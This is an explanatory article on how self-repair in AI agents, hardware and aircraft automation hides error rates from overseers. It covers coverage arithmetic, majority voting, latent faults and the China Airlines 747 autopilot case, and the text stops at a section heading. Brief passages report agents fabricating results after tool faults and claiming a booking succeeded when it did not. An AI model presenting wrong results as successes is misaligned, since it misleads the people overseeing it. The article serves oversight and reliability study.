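# Estimating the true reliability of AI systems that silently repair their own failures

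## How self-repair hides errors from the people in charge

Many computer systems correct some of their own errors before anyone sees a result. Memory hardware restores flipped bits, network software resends lost messages, and AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as search engines and databases) retry failed steps. Self-repair makes these systems more reliable, but it also makes their reliability harder to judge, because the people who oversee them mostly see final results. A final result can look the same whether the system made no errors or made several and repaired them all.

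Self-repair can hide a large difference in error rates from anyone who compares only final results. Suppose two versions of the same agent each run 1,000 tasks. Version A makes 20 errors and repairs 19 of them, while version B makes 80 and repairs 79. Each delivers one wrong result, even though version B makes four times as many errors. If repair then stops working, perhaps because a software update switches off retries, version A will deliver 20 wrong results in the next 1,000 tasks and version B will deliver 80. These numbers are invented, and the example treats each count as an exact rate.

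### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that are often interchangeable in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a flipped bit, a software bug, a failed tool call or a false assumption.

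*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) contains a case that shows a fault, an error and a failure. An agent has to add up revenue from a table, but the tool that reads the table returns only half of the rows. The fault is the cut-off read. The error is the half-table that the agent now treats as the whole. The failure is the agent's report of $32,000 in total revenue, when the correct figure is $48,750.

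Many faults never lead to a failure. A latent fault goes unnoticed until something depends on the faulty part, like a bug in a backup routine that nobody has yet had to run. Whether a problem counts as a fault, an error or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a database stops responding, the database has failed, but for the agent that queries it, this is a fault that the agent may well handle.

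### The basic arithmetic

Three rates describe the two versions of the agent. The underlying error rate is how often errors occur before any repair, per task or per step: 2% of tasks for version A and 8% for version B. Coverage is the probability that the system recovers from a fault or error, given that one has occurred. The term is decades older than language models. Version A repairs 19 errors out of 20, a coverage of 95%, and version B repairs 79 out of 80, or 98.75%. The end-to-end failure rate is the share of tasks whose final result is wrong, whether or not anyone notices. They fit together like this:

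failure rate = underlying error rate × (1 − coverage)

For version A that gives 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. For version B it gives 0.08 × 0.0125 = 0.001.

Version B has the better coverage, so someone who saw only that figure would prefer it, even though its failure rate could rise more if repair weakened. Each percentage point of lost coverage turns one error in every hundred into a failure, so the same loss adds more failures to the version that makes more errors. If both versions lose five points, version A goes from 1 failure per 1,000 tasks to 2, and version B goes from 1 to 5. Version B also does worse if repair stops altogether. But if the share of errors that slip through doubles in each version, from 5% to 10% in A and from 1.25% to 2.5% in B, both have 2 failures per 1,000 tasks.

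The identity assumes that a task contains at most one error and that an unrepaired error always spoils the result. Long tasks break the first assumption. Consider a task of 50 steps with a 1% chance of error at each step, where errors are independent, coverage is 95% and a single unrepaired error ruins the task. The average task contains half an error, so the identity gives a failure rate of 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. The exact answer is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰, about 2.47%. With repair switched off, the identity gives 50% but the exact answer is 39.5%, because a task with two or three errors still counts as one failure.

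Even the exact version assumes that errors are independent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) treat this sort of step-by-step multiplication only as a baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, because one error can change the odds of the next.

Coverage also depends on the mix of faults. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, distinguishes tool faults that produce an explicit error message from faults that return a normal-looking value with the wrong content. Suppose an agent recovers from 99% of the loud kind and 40% of the quiet kind (these figures are also invented). If 90% of faults are loud, overall coverage is 93.1%. If only half are loud, coverage drops to 69.5%, even with the same repair mechanism.

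### Repaired errors, silent failures and harmless faults

Final results hide both repaired errors and silent failures. A repaired error doesn't harm the result, but it uses some of the system's repair capacity and is evidence of how many errors the system makes. A silent failure is a wrong final result presented as right. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end its run with a message that the flight is booked. The task succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database.

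| What happened in the run | Final result | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Right | Success |
| An error, which the system repaired | Right | Success |
| A fault in something the task never used | Right | Success |
| An unrepaired error, which the system reported | Missing or wrong | Failure |
| An unrepaired error, with no report | Wrong | Success |

Four of the five rows look alike from outside, and no single check separates them. Comparing a sample of results with the truth, for instance by looking in the reservation database, will reveal silent failures but no repaired errors, because the repaired results are right. Repaired errors can be found by counting retries and corrections in the logs, but this count misses silent failures in which nothing inside the system detected the error. An overseer who finds no errors in a sample of results may therefore still have version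 B, and a low count of corrections may mean that the system is bad at detecting its errors.

Detection coverage, the probability that a system detects an error when one occurs, needs to be reported separately from the share of errors it repairs. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 errors. The first detects 990, repairs 950 and reports the other 40 as failures, leaving 10 silent failures. The second detects only 950 and repairs them all, leaving 50 silent failures. Both repair 95% of their errors, but the second has five times as many silent failures, even though it repairs every error it detects.

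Authors use different vocabulary, and "silent failure" varies the most. Avižienis and colleagues use it to mean that the system delivers no service at all, and they call a failure without a warning "unsignaled". Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, uses "silent failure" more broadly, for failures whose error signal never reaches a human in a form the human can act on. This would include a scheduled job that never runs and raises no alert. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) applies "silent API failure" to the response of a tool (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). A bad response is an intermediate event, because the agent may still catch it and deliver a correct result.

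The third row of the table also needs care. A masked fault is any fault that does not change the final result, which can happen for two different reasons. The system may have repaired the error that the fault caused, or nothing may have depended on the error. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the system may never need the part of its state that contains the error, or may overwrite that part in time. For example, an agent that misreads a file and then never uses it has avoided a failure by luck.

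Counting harmless errors as repaired ones overstates coverage, the share of errors that the system repairs. Suppose 100 errors occur in 1,000 runs, at most one in each. Sixty are in data that the agent never uses, and the system repairs 39 of the other 40, so one task fails. Comparing one failure with 100 errors gives a coverage of 99%, but the system repaired 39 of the 40 errors that mattered, or 97.5%. Without repair, 40 tasks would fail, not 100. The 60 harmless errors could cause failures later if users ask questions that draw on the unused data, and past runs provide no evidence that the system can repair them.

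### Where repair happens in an agent

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model reads text and writes text, including requests to run a tool. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs the tools, returns their results and handles retries. Anthropic notes that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the two working together, which matters here because either can make repairs. The full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and observations in one run is its trajectory (also "transcript" or "trace"). Trajectories get long (the log of one run that Wang and colleagues follow in detail has 201 events), and an overseer who wants only the answer has little reason to read them.

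When an AI agent looks up last year's revenue, the lowest level of self-repair is in the memory hardware, which stores extra bits so that it can restore a damaged one. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) uses a simplified memory cell as its running example. The cell holds each bit in three copies and returns the value that at least two of them share. It still returns the right value if one copy loses its charge, but if a second copy does too before the next write refreshes all three, it returns the wrong value without warning. From outside, a cell with one damaged copy looks identical to an intact one, even though it is one fault away from a silent failure.

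The next layer is the network, where software resends a message if no confirmation arrives. Above that, the harness can repeat a tool call that timed out or recheck a suspicious result, as the harness in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* does once before it selects an action. The harness can also switch to a different model when the usual one does not respond. The personal assistant that Wu operates does this automatically across eight model providers.

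Last, the model makes its own second attempts. It reads an error message and corrects a misspelled argument, or picks another tool, or criticises its draft and rewrites it. Network software retries by sending the same message again, whereas a model, as Wang and colleagues observe, generates the request afresh, so its content may change. The new request may fix the error, but it may also introduce another.

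Some of these repairs are much easier to trace than others. A memory controller can keep a count of corrected bits, and a harness can log each retry if someone has programmed it to. The model's corrections may appear only in the text of the trajectory, mixed in with everything else the model wrote.

Stacked repair layers can hide the failure of one of them. Suppose three layers each independently repair 90% of the errors that reach them. Of 1,000 original errors, 100 get past the lowest layer, 10 get past the middle one, and one reaches the user. If the middle layer stops working, 10 reach the user. That is ten times as many as before but still only 1% of the original errors, and if the volume of work is large enough, people could mistake the increase for bad luck. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking on its own will "conceal a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective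 redundancy", and add that practical systems generally combine it with error detection for that reason.

### What "true reliability" can mean

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards agency, follows an international standard in defining reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, "under given conditions". For a self-repairing system, the state of the repair machinery is one of those conditions, so the true reliability of version B can mean two things, depending on that state.

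Reliability can mean the failure rate under present conditions, with repair working as it does now. In that sense, both versions fail once in 1,000 tasks and can be called equally reliable. The only difficulty is that silent failures may make the visible failure rate lower than the real one. Anyone deciding whether to rely on today's answers needs the real rate.

It can also mean the failure rate to expect when repair is weaker. This is closer to what NIST lists separately as robustness, the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. It is a range of values because repair can weaken a little or a lot. If half of the repairs stop succeeding, version A fails about 10 times per 1,000 tasks and version B about 40 times. Anyone who plans to shorten time limits, drop a backup provider or stop having a person check the results needs this second estimate, which current failure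 rates alone cannot provide.

A working repair mechanism can also fall short because it can't make enough repairs. A system's safety margin is how much more error or load it can absorb before its end-to-end failure rate rises sharply. Retries take time and money, so suppose the budget allows at most 100 repairs per 1,000 tasks. Version A uses 19 of them and version B uses 79. Then the tools get worse, and errors rise by half in both versions. Version A now makes 30 errors and fails once or twice if its coverage is unchanged. Version B makes 120 errors, runs out of repairs at 100, and fails at least 20 times. An overseer could have predicted this only by knowing how many repairs version B was already making, and estimating that number is a separate statistical problem.

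## Majority voting and the chance that recovery works, 1952 to 1989

The memory cell that keeps three copies of every bit relies on majority voting, a method from the era of vacuum tubes. In January 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave five lectures at the California Institute of Technology on how to get reliable answers from a machine whose parts make errors. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), the text of those lectures, works out how much error a majority vote can correct and when voting stops helping.

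### A vote by a gate that makes errors

Von Neumann's basic part is a majority gate, which has three on/off inputs and outputs the signal that at least two of them carry. Suppose all three inputs should carry the same signal, and each is independently wrong with probability η. The majority is wrong if two or three inputs are wrong, which has probability 3η² − 2η³, or 2.8% when η = 10%.

The gate makes errors too. With probability ε it malfunctions and outputs the opposite of the majority. The output is therefore wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate malfunctions. Adding the two cases gives

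output error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

For a majority gate with ε = 1%, inputs that are wrong 10% of the time produce an output that is wrong 3.7% of the time. If three such outputs, computed independently, feed another majority gate, the error drops to 1.4%, and after a few more rounds it settles at about 1.03%. It can't drop below 1%, because nothing checks the last gate.

With ε = 20%, the same procedure increases the error. An error of 10% becomes 21.7%, then 27.2%, and climbs towards 50%, where the output is no better than a coin toss. The threshold is ε = 1/6. If the input error is 1/2 − d, then d measures how much better the signal is than a coin toss. A perfect vote turns d into 1.5d − 2d³, which is always less than 1.5d. The gate's own errors then multiply the result by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 1/6 that factor is 2/3, which cancels the 1.5, so every round of voting makes the signal worse.

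This shows only that von Neumann's method fails at an error rate of 1/6. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, Evans and Schulman (2003) report a 1991 proof by Hajek and Weller that no circuit of three-input gates computes reliably at or above that error rate, provided each gate feeds only one other gate. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs, and their formula gives a limit of about 23% for five inputs.

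A practical circuit has to compute as well as vote, and the inputs to a computing step usually carry different signals, so their errors add up. Von Neumann alternated computing steps with votes, and his proof for this design holds only if gates malfunction less than 0.73% of the time. The design also roughly triples the number of gates for each additional step in the calculation. He worked out that a calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates.

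His alternative was to replace each wire with a bundle of wires. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle are on, the bundle means "yes". If at most 7% are on, it means "no", and anything in between counts as a malfunction. He considered a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every 5 microseconds, with a target of one error every eight hours on average. With parts that malfunction 0.5% of the time, it would need about 14,000 wires per bundle, which he called impractical for the technology of his day. Bundles also hide errors, because a bundle with 94% of its wires on gives the same "yes" as one with 99% on, although the first is much closer to malfunctioning.

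The calculations depend on errors being independent. Von Neumann shuffled the wires between stages to keep errors independent, and warned that a machine could otherwise store its errors and keep repeating them. He also called a constant error rate ε unrealistic, because a part's error rate may vary with its inputs, past and surroundings.

### Three copies and a vote

Engineers soon applied voting to whole sections of a computer, a design they call triple modular redundancy. Three identical copies do the same work and a voting circuit passes on the majority result. Let R be the probability that one copy works throughout a given period, and assume for now that the voter never fails. The system works if all three copies work (probability R³) or if exactly two do (probability 3R²(1 − R)). The sum is

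reliability = 3R² − 2R³

With R = 0.9 this gives 0.972, so triplication cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%.

Suppose one copy stops working and nobody notices, as can happen in the memory cell. Both of the others must then keep working through the next period, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The system is now less reliable than a single copy, although every output so far has been right.

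After one period, a quarter of the systems that have never given a wrong output contain a dead copy (0.243 of 0.972). The table follows the systems that are still working, if nobody replaces dead copies and a copy's chance of dying does not change with age.

| Period | Working systems with a dead copy at the start | Chance of getting through the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 25% | 93.2% |
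| 3 | 41% | 90.5% |
| 4 | 53% | 88.7% |

A single working copy has a 90% chance of surviving each period. By the fourth period, a triplicated system that has never failed is, on average, less likely to survive the period than one copy that is known to work. If someone replaced dead copies between periods, the triplicated system's chance would stay at 97.2% per period, and 89% of systems would last all four periods instead of 73%.

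Without repair, triplication helps only on short missions, while two copies are unlikely to fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, pointed out that it brings no gain once a single copy's reliability R is below 0.5. On longer missions, the triplicated system is less reliable than a single copy. If copies fail at a constant rate, its mean time to failure is only 5/6 of a single copy's.

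### Imperfect voters

Lyons and Vanderkulk were designing for space and military computers that nobody could service during operation. In their example, a computer must run for as long as its own mean time to failure, and a single machine has only a 37% chance of doing so. Triplicating the whole machine would not help, because majority voting improves reliability only when each copy has more than a 50% chance of working. They therefore divided the computer into modules and triplicated each one, with votes between modules. Voting works well on the modules because each is far more reliable than the whole machine. With perfect voters, 60 modules raise the computer's reliability to 95%, and a finer division can bring it arbitrarily close to 100%.

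Voters can fail too, so Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated them as well. A single failed voter then does no more harm than a single failed module. But dividing the computer into more modules requires more voters, and beyond some point the added voters lower its reliability. If the voting circuitry for each module has a reliability of 0.999, the computer's reliability peaks at 0.988 with about 1,000 modules. At that point each module is about as likely to fail as its voter, and the machine needs about six times the equipment of the original. A reliability of 0.95 takes only 67 modules and 3.2 times the equipment.

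Lyons and Vanderkulk also simulated a hypothetical triplicated computer on an IBM 704. The program broke components at random, one at a time, until the simulated machine failed, and counted how many had broken, which is a direct measure of the safety margin. While a computer is running, its voters could supply some of the same information. They noted that a modified voter can show which part has failed, even if the fault comes and goes, and that staff can replace the part without stopping the computer. Periodic tests of every copy can also identify failed parts.

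### Coverage

A voter can outvote a faulty copy without anyone knowing which copy it is. Recovery is harder in a system with standby spares, which runs only one copy of each part. When that copy fails, the system has to detect the fault, work out which part failed and switch in a spare, and any of these steps can go wrong.

In 1969 Bouricius, Carter and Schneider at IBM put all of this into a single number, the coverage. According to Bobbio (1990), in *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, they defined it as the probability of surviving the failure of a part "without irreparable damage". Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, traces the idea to a 1967 report by the same group.

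Coverage limits what spares can achieve. *Reliability Estimation Procedures and CARE* (Mathur, 1971) describes a NASA program for calculating the reliability of spacecraft computers. Its sample problem is a computer with eight modules that each fail once every two years on average, with a coverage of 0.99 and missions of up to 12 years. Over 12 years, the computer would have about 48 faults on average. Even with unlimited spares, its chance of recovering from 48 faults is only 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62%. The program's default coverage was 0.999, which would raise that chance to 95%. A small difference in the assumed coverage can therefore determine whether a design looks acceptable. Researchers later began to measure coverage by causing faults on purpose.

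Coverage also changes as a system loses parts. N. Eva Wu, in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, gives values for a group of redundant interface units in an aircraft's flight controls. A majority vote handles a fault with probability 0.992 when four units are working and 0.99 when three are. If only two are left and they disagree, neither can outvote the other, so coverage drops to 0.89. A last remaining unit has to monitor itself, and its coverage is 0.75. Measuring coverage only on an intact system would therefore overestimate it for a damaged one.

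### A pair with repair

Telephone companies used duplicated equipment with repair, so that one unit could carry on while technicians fixed the other. In *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, Arnold (1973) of Bell Telephone Laboratories argued that some single faults can stop such a system, for example by preventing the switch to the healthy unit. The usual reasoning had been that only two faults close together could stop it. He showed that even a small number of these single faults may severely reduce the mean time to failure.

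A short derivation shows how large the effect is. Let L be the fault rate of each unit, M the repair rate and c the coverage, and suppose both units run all the time. Call the mean time to failure A when both units work and B when only one does.

With both units working, the first fault arrives after 1/(2L) hours on average. With probability c the system carries on with one unit, and otherwise it fails at once. So

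A = 1/(2L) + cB

With one unit working, the next event is either a second fault, which stops the system, or the end of the repair. The average wait is 1/(L + M), and the repair finishes first with probability M/(L + M). So

B = 1/(L + M) + [M/(L + M)]A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

mean time to failure = [L(1 + 2c) + M] / [2L(L + M(1 − c))]

Suppose each unit has one fault per 1,000 hours (L = 0.001). The table compares repairs that take 10 hours on average (M = 0.1) with repairs that take one hour (M = 1).

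| Coverage | Mean time to failure, 10-hour repair | Mean time to failure, 1-hour repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,500 hours | 501,500 hours |
| 0.99 | 25,700 hours | 45,600 hours |
| 0.9 | 4,700 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 0.5 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

With 10-hour repairs, lowering coverage from 1 to 0.99 halves the mean time to failure. A second fault interrupts a repair only about 1% of the time, so if 1% of first faults also stop the system, failures roughly double. At a coverage of 0.9, most failures come from a single fault, so repairing ten times faster increases the mean time to failure by only about 6%. With perfect coverage, the same speedup multiplies it by almost ten. At a coverage of 0.5, the pair lasts no longer on average than a single unit, however fast the repairs are.

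Operators would find it hard to tell which row of the table describes their pair. The pair has a fault about every 500 hours, so five faults take roughly 2,500 hours. A system with a coverage of 0.99 recovers from all five 95% of the time, but a system with a coverage of 0.9 still does so 59% of the time. Five consecutive recoveries are therefore weak evidence that coverage is 0.99 rather than 0.9, even though the two systems differ more than fivefold in mean time to failure. The formula also assumes that repair begins at once, which is true only if someone notices the first fault.

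### When more redundancy or a second try does harm

Adding parts to a system also adds faults, and each fault is another chance for recovery to go wrong. Eva Wu found that reducing the interface units from four to three slightly increased the reliability of the flight controls. Her approximation for the chance of failure during a flight multiplies the number of units by the fault rate of each unit, the length of the flight and the share of first faults that the system fails to handle. The number of units times that share is 4 × 0.008 = 0.032 for four units and 3 × 0.01 = 0.030 for three. The fourth unit helps the system handle a larger share of first faults, but not by enough to make up for the faults it adds.

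In Bavuso's model of a fault-tolerant aircraft computer, increasing the memory modules from eight to ten similarly raised the probability of failure over ten hours. This is weaker evidence against redundancy, because the model counted any second fault during a recovery as a system failure. The real machine could survive many such double faults, and Bavuso expected extra modules to improve reliability in a more realistic model.

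A system can also become less reliable by keeping a part that has produced an error. Many faults are transient. Electrical noise may flip a bit, for instance, and the part then works normally again. When a system detects an error, it can either remove the part permanently or keep using it in case the fault has passed. Keeping it can save a good part, but the fault may still be there, and the system may not detect the next error it causes. Using mathematical models, Dugan and Trivedi (1989) concluded in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* that this risk can outweigh the benefit unless error detection is nearly perfect.

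Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that removing a part leaves the system short of spares and so causes 1 failure per 1,000 removals later in the mission. Suppose also that in 20% of cases the fault is still present at the second try and causes another error. If detection coverage is 99%, the system misses 1% of these errors, which gives 2 silent failures per 1,000 second tries. The system detects the other errors and removes the part, which adds about 0.2 failures. Trying again therefore causes about 2.2 failures per 1,000, more than twice as many as removing the part straight away. With 99.9% coverage, the total drops to about 0.4, and trying again is the better policy. The break-even point is about 99.6% coverage. The second try succeeds 80% of the time in both cases, so its success rate does not show which policy is safer.

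## Hidden faults and automation that compensates for them, 1978 to 2018

A failed copy in a triplicated computer is a latent fault, since nothing goes wrong until a second copy fails. Aircraft have the same problem with backup equipment. A small plane may carry a standby alternator to supply electricity if the main one stops. If the standby breaks first, the flight continues as normal, and the pilot finds out only when the main alternator stops too.

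### Testing equipment that nobody is using

Nowlan and Heap (1978), who worked for United Airlines, reduced all scheduled maintenance to four kinds of task in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*. Three are inspecting a part for signs that it is about to fail, overhauling it before it reaches a maximum age, and discarding it before that age. The fourth, a separate category for hidden faults, is looking for failures that have already happened but that the crew could not notice. *The Savvy Aviator #47*, an AVweb column that explains the method, gives the examples of a standby alternator, voltage regulator or vacuum pump. Their failure matters because it can make a later failure more serious.

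A short calculation shows how much protection a scheduled test gives. Let λ be the rate at which the backup breaks and T the time between tests. If λT is small, the chance that the backup breaks between one test and the next is about λT. The fault is equally likely to occur at any moment in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, until the next test. The share of time during which the backup is broken is therefore

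average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

Suppose a standby alternator breaks once every 10,000 flight hours on average, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. The formula gives an unavailability of 5%, close to the exact figure of 4.8%. If the main alternator fails 500 times across a large fleet, about 25 of those failures will leave an aircraft with no alternator. Testing every 100 hours would reduce that number to two or three. Without tests, 63% of the standby alternators would have failed after 10,000 hours, but every flight before the first double failure would have looked normal.

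The tests also give an estimate of the fault rate, which normal flights cannot. With these numbers, mechanics will find the backup alternator dead in nearly 10% of tests. That is about twice its average unavailability, because each test comes at the end of an interval, when the alternator has had the most time to break.

The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, that repair is immediate, and that the main unit and the backup break independently. A shared cause, such as water in the electrical compartment, could break both at once, no matter how often they are tested.

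### How automatic control hides a trend

A mechanic can test a backup because it is idle, but a fault in running equipment is harder to notice when an automatic controller compensates for it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting every change in the variable it controls, so operators see no trend until the process is out of control. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic process and take over if something goes wrong.

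A household thermostat shows the effect (the numbers are invented). A house needs 4 kilowatts of heat in winter, and its heater can deliver 10, so the thermostat runs the heater 40% of the time. If the heater loses 1 kilowatt of capacity every month and the weather stays the same, it runs 57% of the time after three months, 80% after five, and all the time after six. The thermometer shows 20 °C throughout those six months, and the house gets cold in the seventh, when the heater's capacity falls below 4 kilowatts.

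Bainbridge proposed that the automatic equipment should also monitor the variables for unusual movement. In the house, the temperature hardly moves while the thermostat works, so the useful variable is the heater's running time, which shows both that something is getting worse and how much capacity is left. An operator of AI agents could track retries per task in the same way.

She also disagreed with engineers who wanted computers to fail gradually, as people do, rather than all at once. Gradual decline makes a failure harder to notice, and she wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A system that repairs itself can keep working and still make the fault obvious by reporting it.

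Asking a person to watch more carefully is a poor substitute. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms can monitor the system instead, but a broken alarm is itself a latent fault that someone has to notice.

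Operators who do notice a problem may not be ready to deal with it. Bainbridge reported that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a failing automatic controller doesn't have that time to prepare, and may also be out of practice.

### The China Airlines 747

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on autopilot at 41,000 feet. When the automatic throttle called for more power, the outer right engine did not speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later, it stopped. In its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorder.

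With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot could not control the rudder. It could only compensate by turning the control wheel, which moves surfaces on the wings, up to 22.9° to the left.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centred | Level |
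| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

Between 10:12:30 and 10:13:43 the autopilot's correction more than tripled, while the bank angle changed by about one degree. At 10:13:10 the autopilot was already using 87% of the correction available to it. Half a minute later it had none left, and the aircraft began to roll to the right.

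The crew knew about the engine but did not notice the growing correction. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, showed at most a slight bank to the left, and the heading changed by only about four degrees in almost three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign in the cockpit that things were getting worse was the position of the control wheel. It was in plain view, but the captain did not normally check it when scanning his instruments, and his hands were not on it.

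The captain concentrated on the airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, but by then the aircraft was banking at 64°, and it rolled over into a dive. It lost about 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes before he regained control, and two people suffered serious injuries.

According to the NTSB, the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. This explains why the bank angle gave the crew no warning before 10:13:43, but not why the captain did not look at the attitude indicator during the following minute, when it showed a growing bank to the right. The NTSB therefore named his preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. He had been trained to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot when an engine failed. If he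 had done so early, he would have had to make the growing correction by hand and would probably have noticed it.

### Norman's diagnosis

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used the same accident to argue that poor feedback was to blame and that critics were wrong to fault automation as such. The autopilot worked well until it reached its limit, but it gave the crew almost no sign of how much it was compensating.

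He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, this too would be a kind of automation. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have said so and wondered aloud what was going on, whereas the autopilot made the same correction silently.

A fuel leak on another flight, reported to NASA in 1987, shows how little feedback may be enough to reveal a hidden fault. The second officer noticed that the level in one tank was falling, although all three engines were drawing fuel from a different tank. He mentioned it without knowing the cause. The captain sent him to look at the wing and then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. It was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and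 the autopilot had been compensating without anyone noticing.

Norman also described a case in which feedback was missing but automation played no part, the 1979 crash of a commuter plane that came in too low on Cape Cod. The first officer told the captain that the plane was too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered, so the silence did not alarm the first officer. The captain may have been incapacitated or dead. In an earlier simulator study at United Airlines, captains pretended to be incapacitated during the landing approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

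These cases support Norman's claim that silence is dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying. They are weaker evidence that more reporting from the autopilot would have saved the 747. The first officer did tell the captain that the aircraft was banking, but only around the time the captain disconnected the autopilot. An earlier report that the correction was nearing its limit would have given the crew more time, though a captain absorbed in the airspeed might have missed that too.

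Norman wanted automation to give continual, informal feedback, like the comments that members of a good crew give each other, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to design it. The crews in his examples technically already had the information, because the autopilot moved the same control wheel that the pilots used. He did not want more alarms. Each instrument typically had its own alarm with a single threshold, and these alarms were so numerous and unreliable that they caused problems of their own. They would also give no warning of a trend until it crossed the threshold.

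### Stored data that nobody reads

Archives have latent faults on a much larger scale. A disk can lose a few bits or develop an unreadable spot, and nobody will know until someone tries to read that part, perhaps decades later. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2005) works out how these faults affect data that an archive keeps in two copies.

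The model has two kinds of fault. The system detects a visible fault, such as a disk crash, immediately and starts to repair it from the other copy. A latent fault stays unrepaired until something detects it. In either case, the window of vulnerability lasts from when the fault occurs until the repair is complete. If the other copy develops a fault during this window, the data are lost.

Baker and colleagues' main example is a disk with one visible fault per 1.4 million hours and a repair time of 20 minutes. Following earlier research, they assumed that latent faults are five times as common, or one per 280,000 hours. The window lasts 20 minutes after a visible fault, but after a latent fault it also includes the time until someone finds the fault.

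If nobody ever checks the copies, a latent fault in one stays unrepaired, and the other will almost certainly develop a fault eventually. The calculation therefore treats every latent fault as a loss of data, which gives a mean time to data loss of 280,000 hours, or 32 years.

Now suppose the archive checks each copy three times a year by reading all the data and comparing it with a checksum or the other copy. The checks are 2,920 hours apart, so a latent fault goes undetected for 1,460 hours on average. The chance of another latent fault in that time is 1,460 / 280,000, or about 0.5%, which is the same λT/2 as for the standby alternator. Only about one latent fault in 192 now leads to data loss, so the mean time to data loss is 192 times as long.

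| Case | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.0 years | 79.0% |
| Three checks a year | 6,128.7 years | 0.8% |
| Three checks a year, correlated faults | 612.9 years | 7.8% |

The comparison between the first two rows somewhat overstates the benefit of checking, because both figures come from simplified calculations. The 32-year figure leaves out the wait for the second fault, which would add about 27 years at these rates. The 6,128.7-year figure ignores cases in which the second fault is visible. The paper's complete formula includes them and gives about 5,100 years. With both corrections, checking still makes the data last nearly 90 times as long.

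In the last row, the two copies no longer develop faults independently. Once one copy has a fault, the next fault arrives ten times sooner than it otherwise would, for instance because the copies share a power supply, a software bug or a careless administrator. Baker and colleagues describe the factor of ten as conservative. At their lower bound for independence, the second fault would arrive several hundred thousand times sooner. Adding copies helps much less when faults are correlated. If the system detects every fault immediately, a third copy multiplies the mean time to data loss in their model by about four million when the copies are independent, but by only ten at the lower bound.

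The paper also assumes that a check finds every latent fault, an assumption it calls unrealistic. If one latent fault in ten were of a kind that checks can never find, those faults alone would cause a data loss about every 320 years. The mean time to data loss would then fall from over 6,000 years to roughly 300, and checking more often would hardly raise it.

Ordinary use does not replace deliberate checks. An archive may serve many requests, but people rarely ask for any particular item, so latent faults can accumulate in items that go unread. Checks can also cause faults. To check a backup tape, someone has to fetch it from storage, load it and put it back, and both the handling and the reading can damage it. This was one reason Baker and colleagues preferred copies on disks, which a computer can check without anyone touching them.

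### A required number for cars

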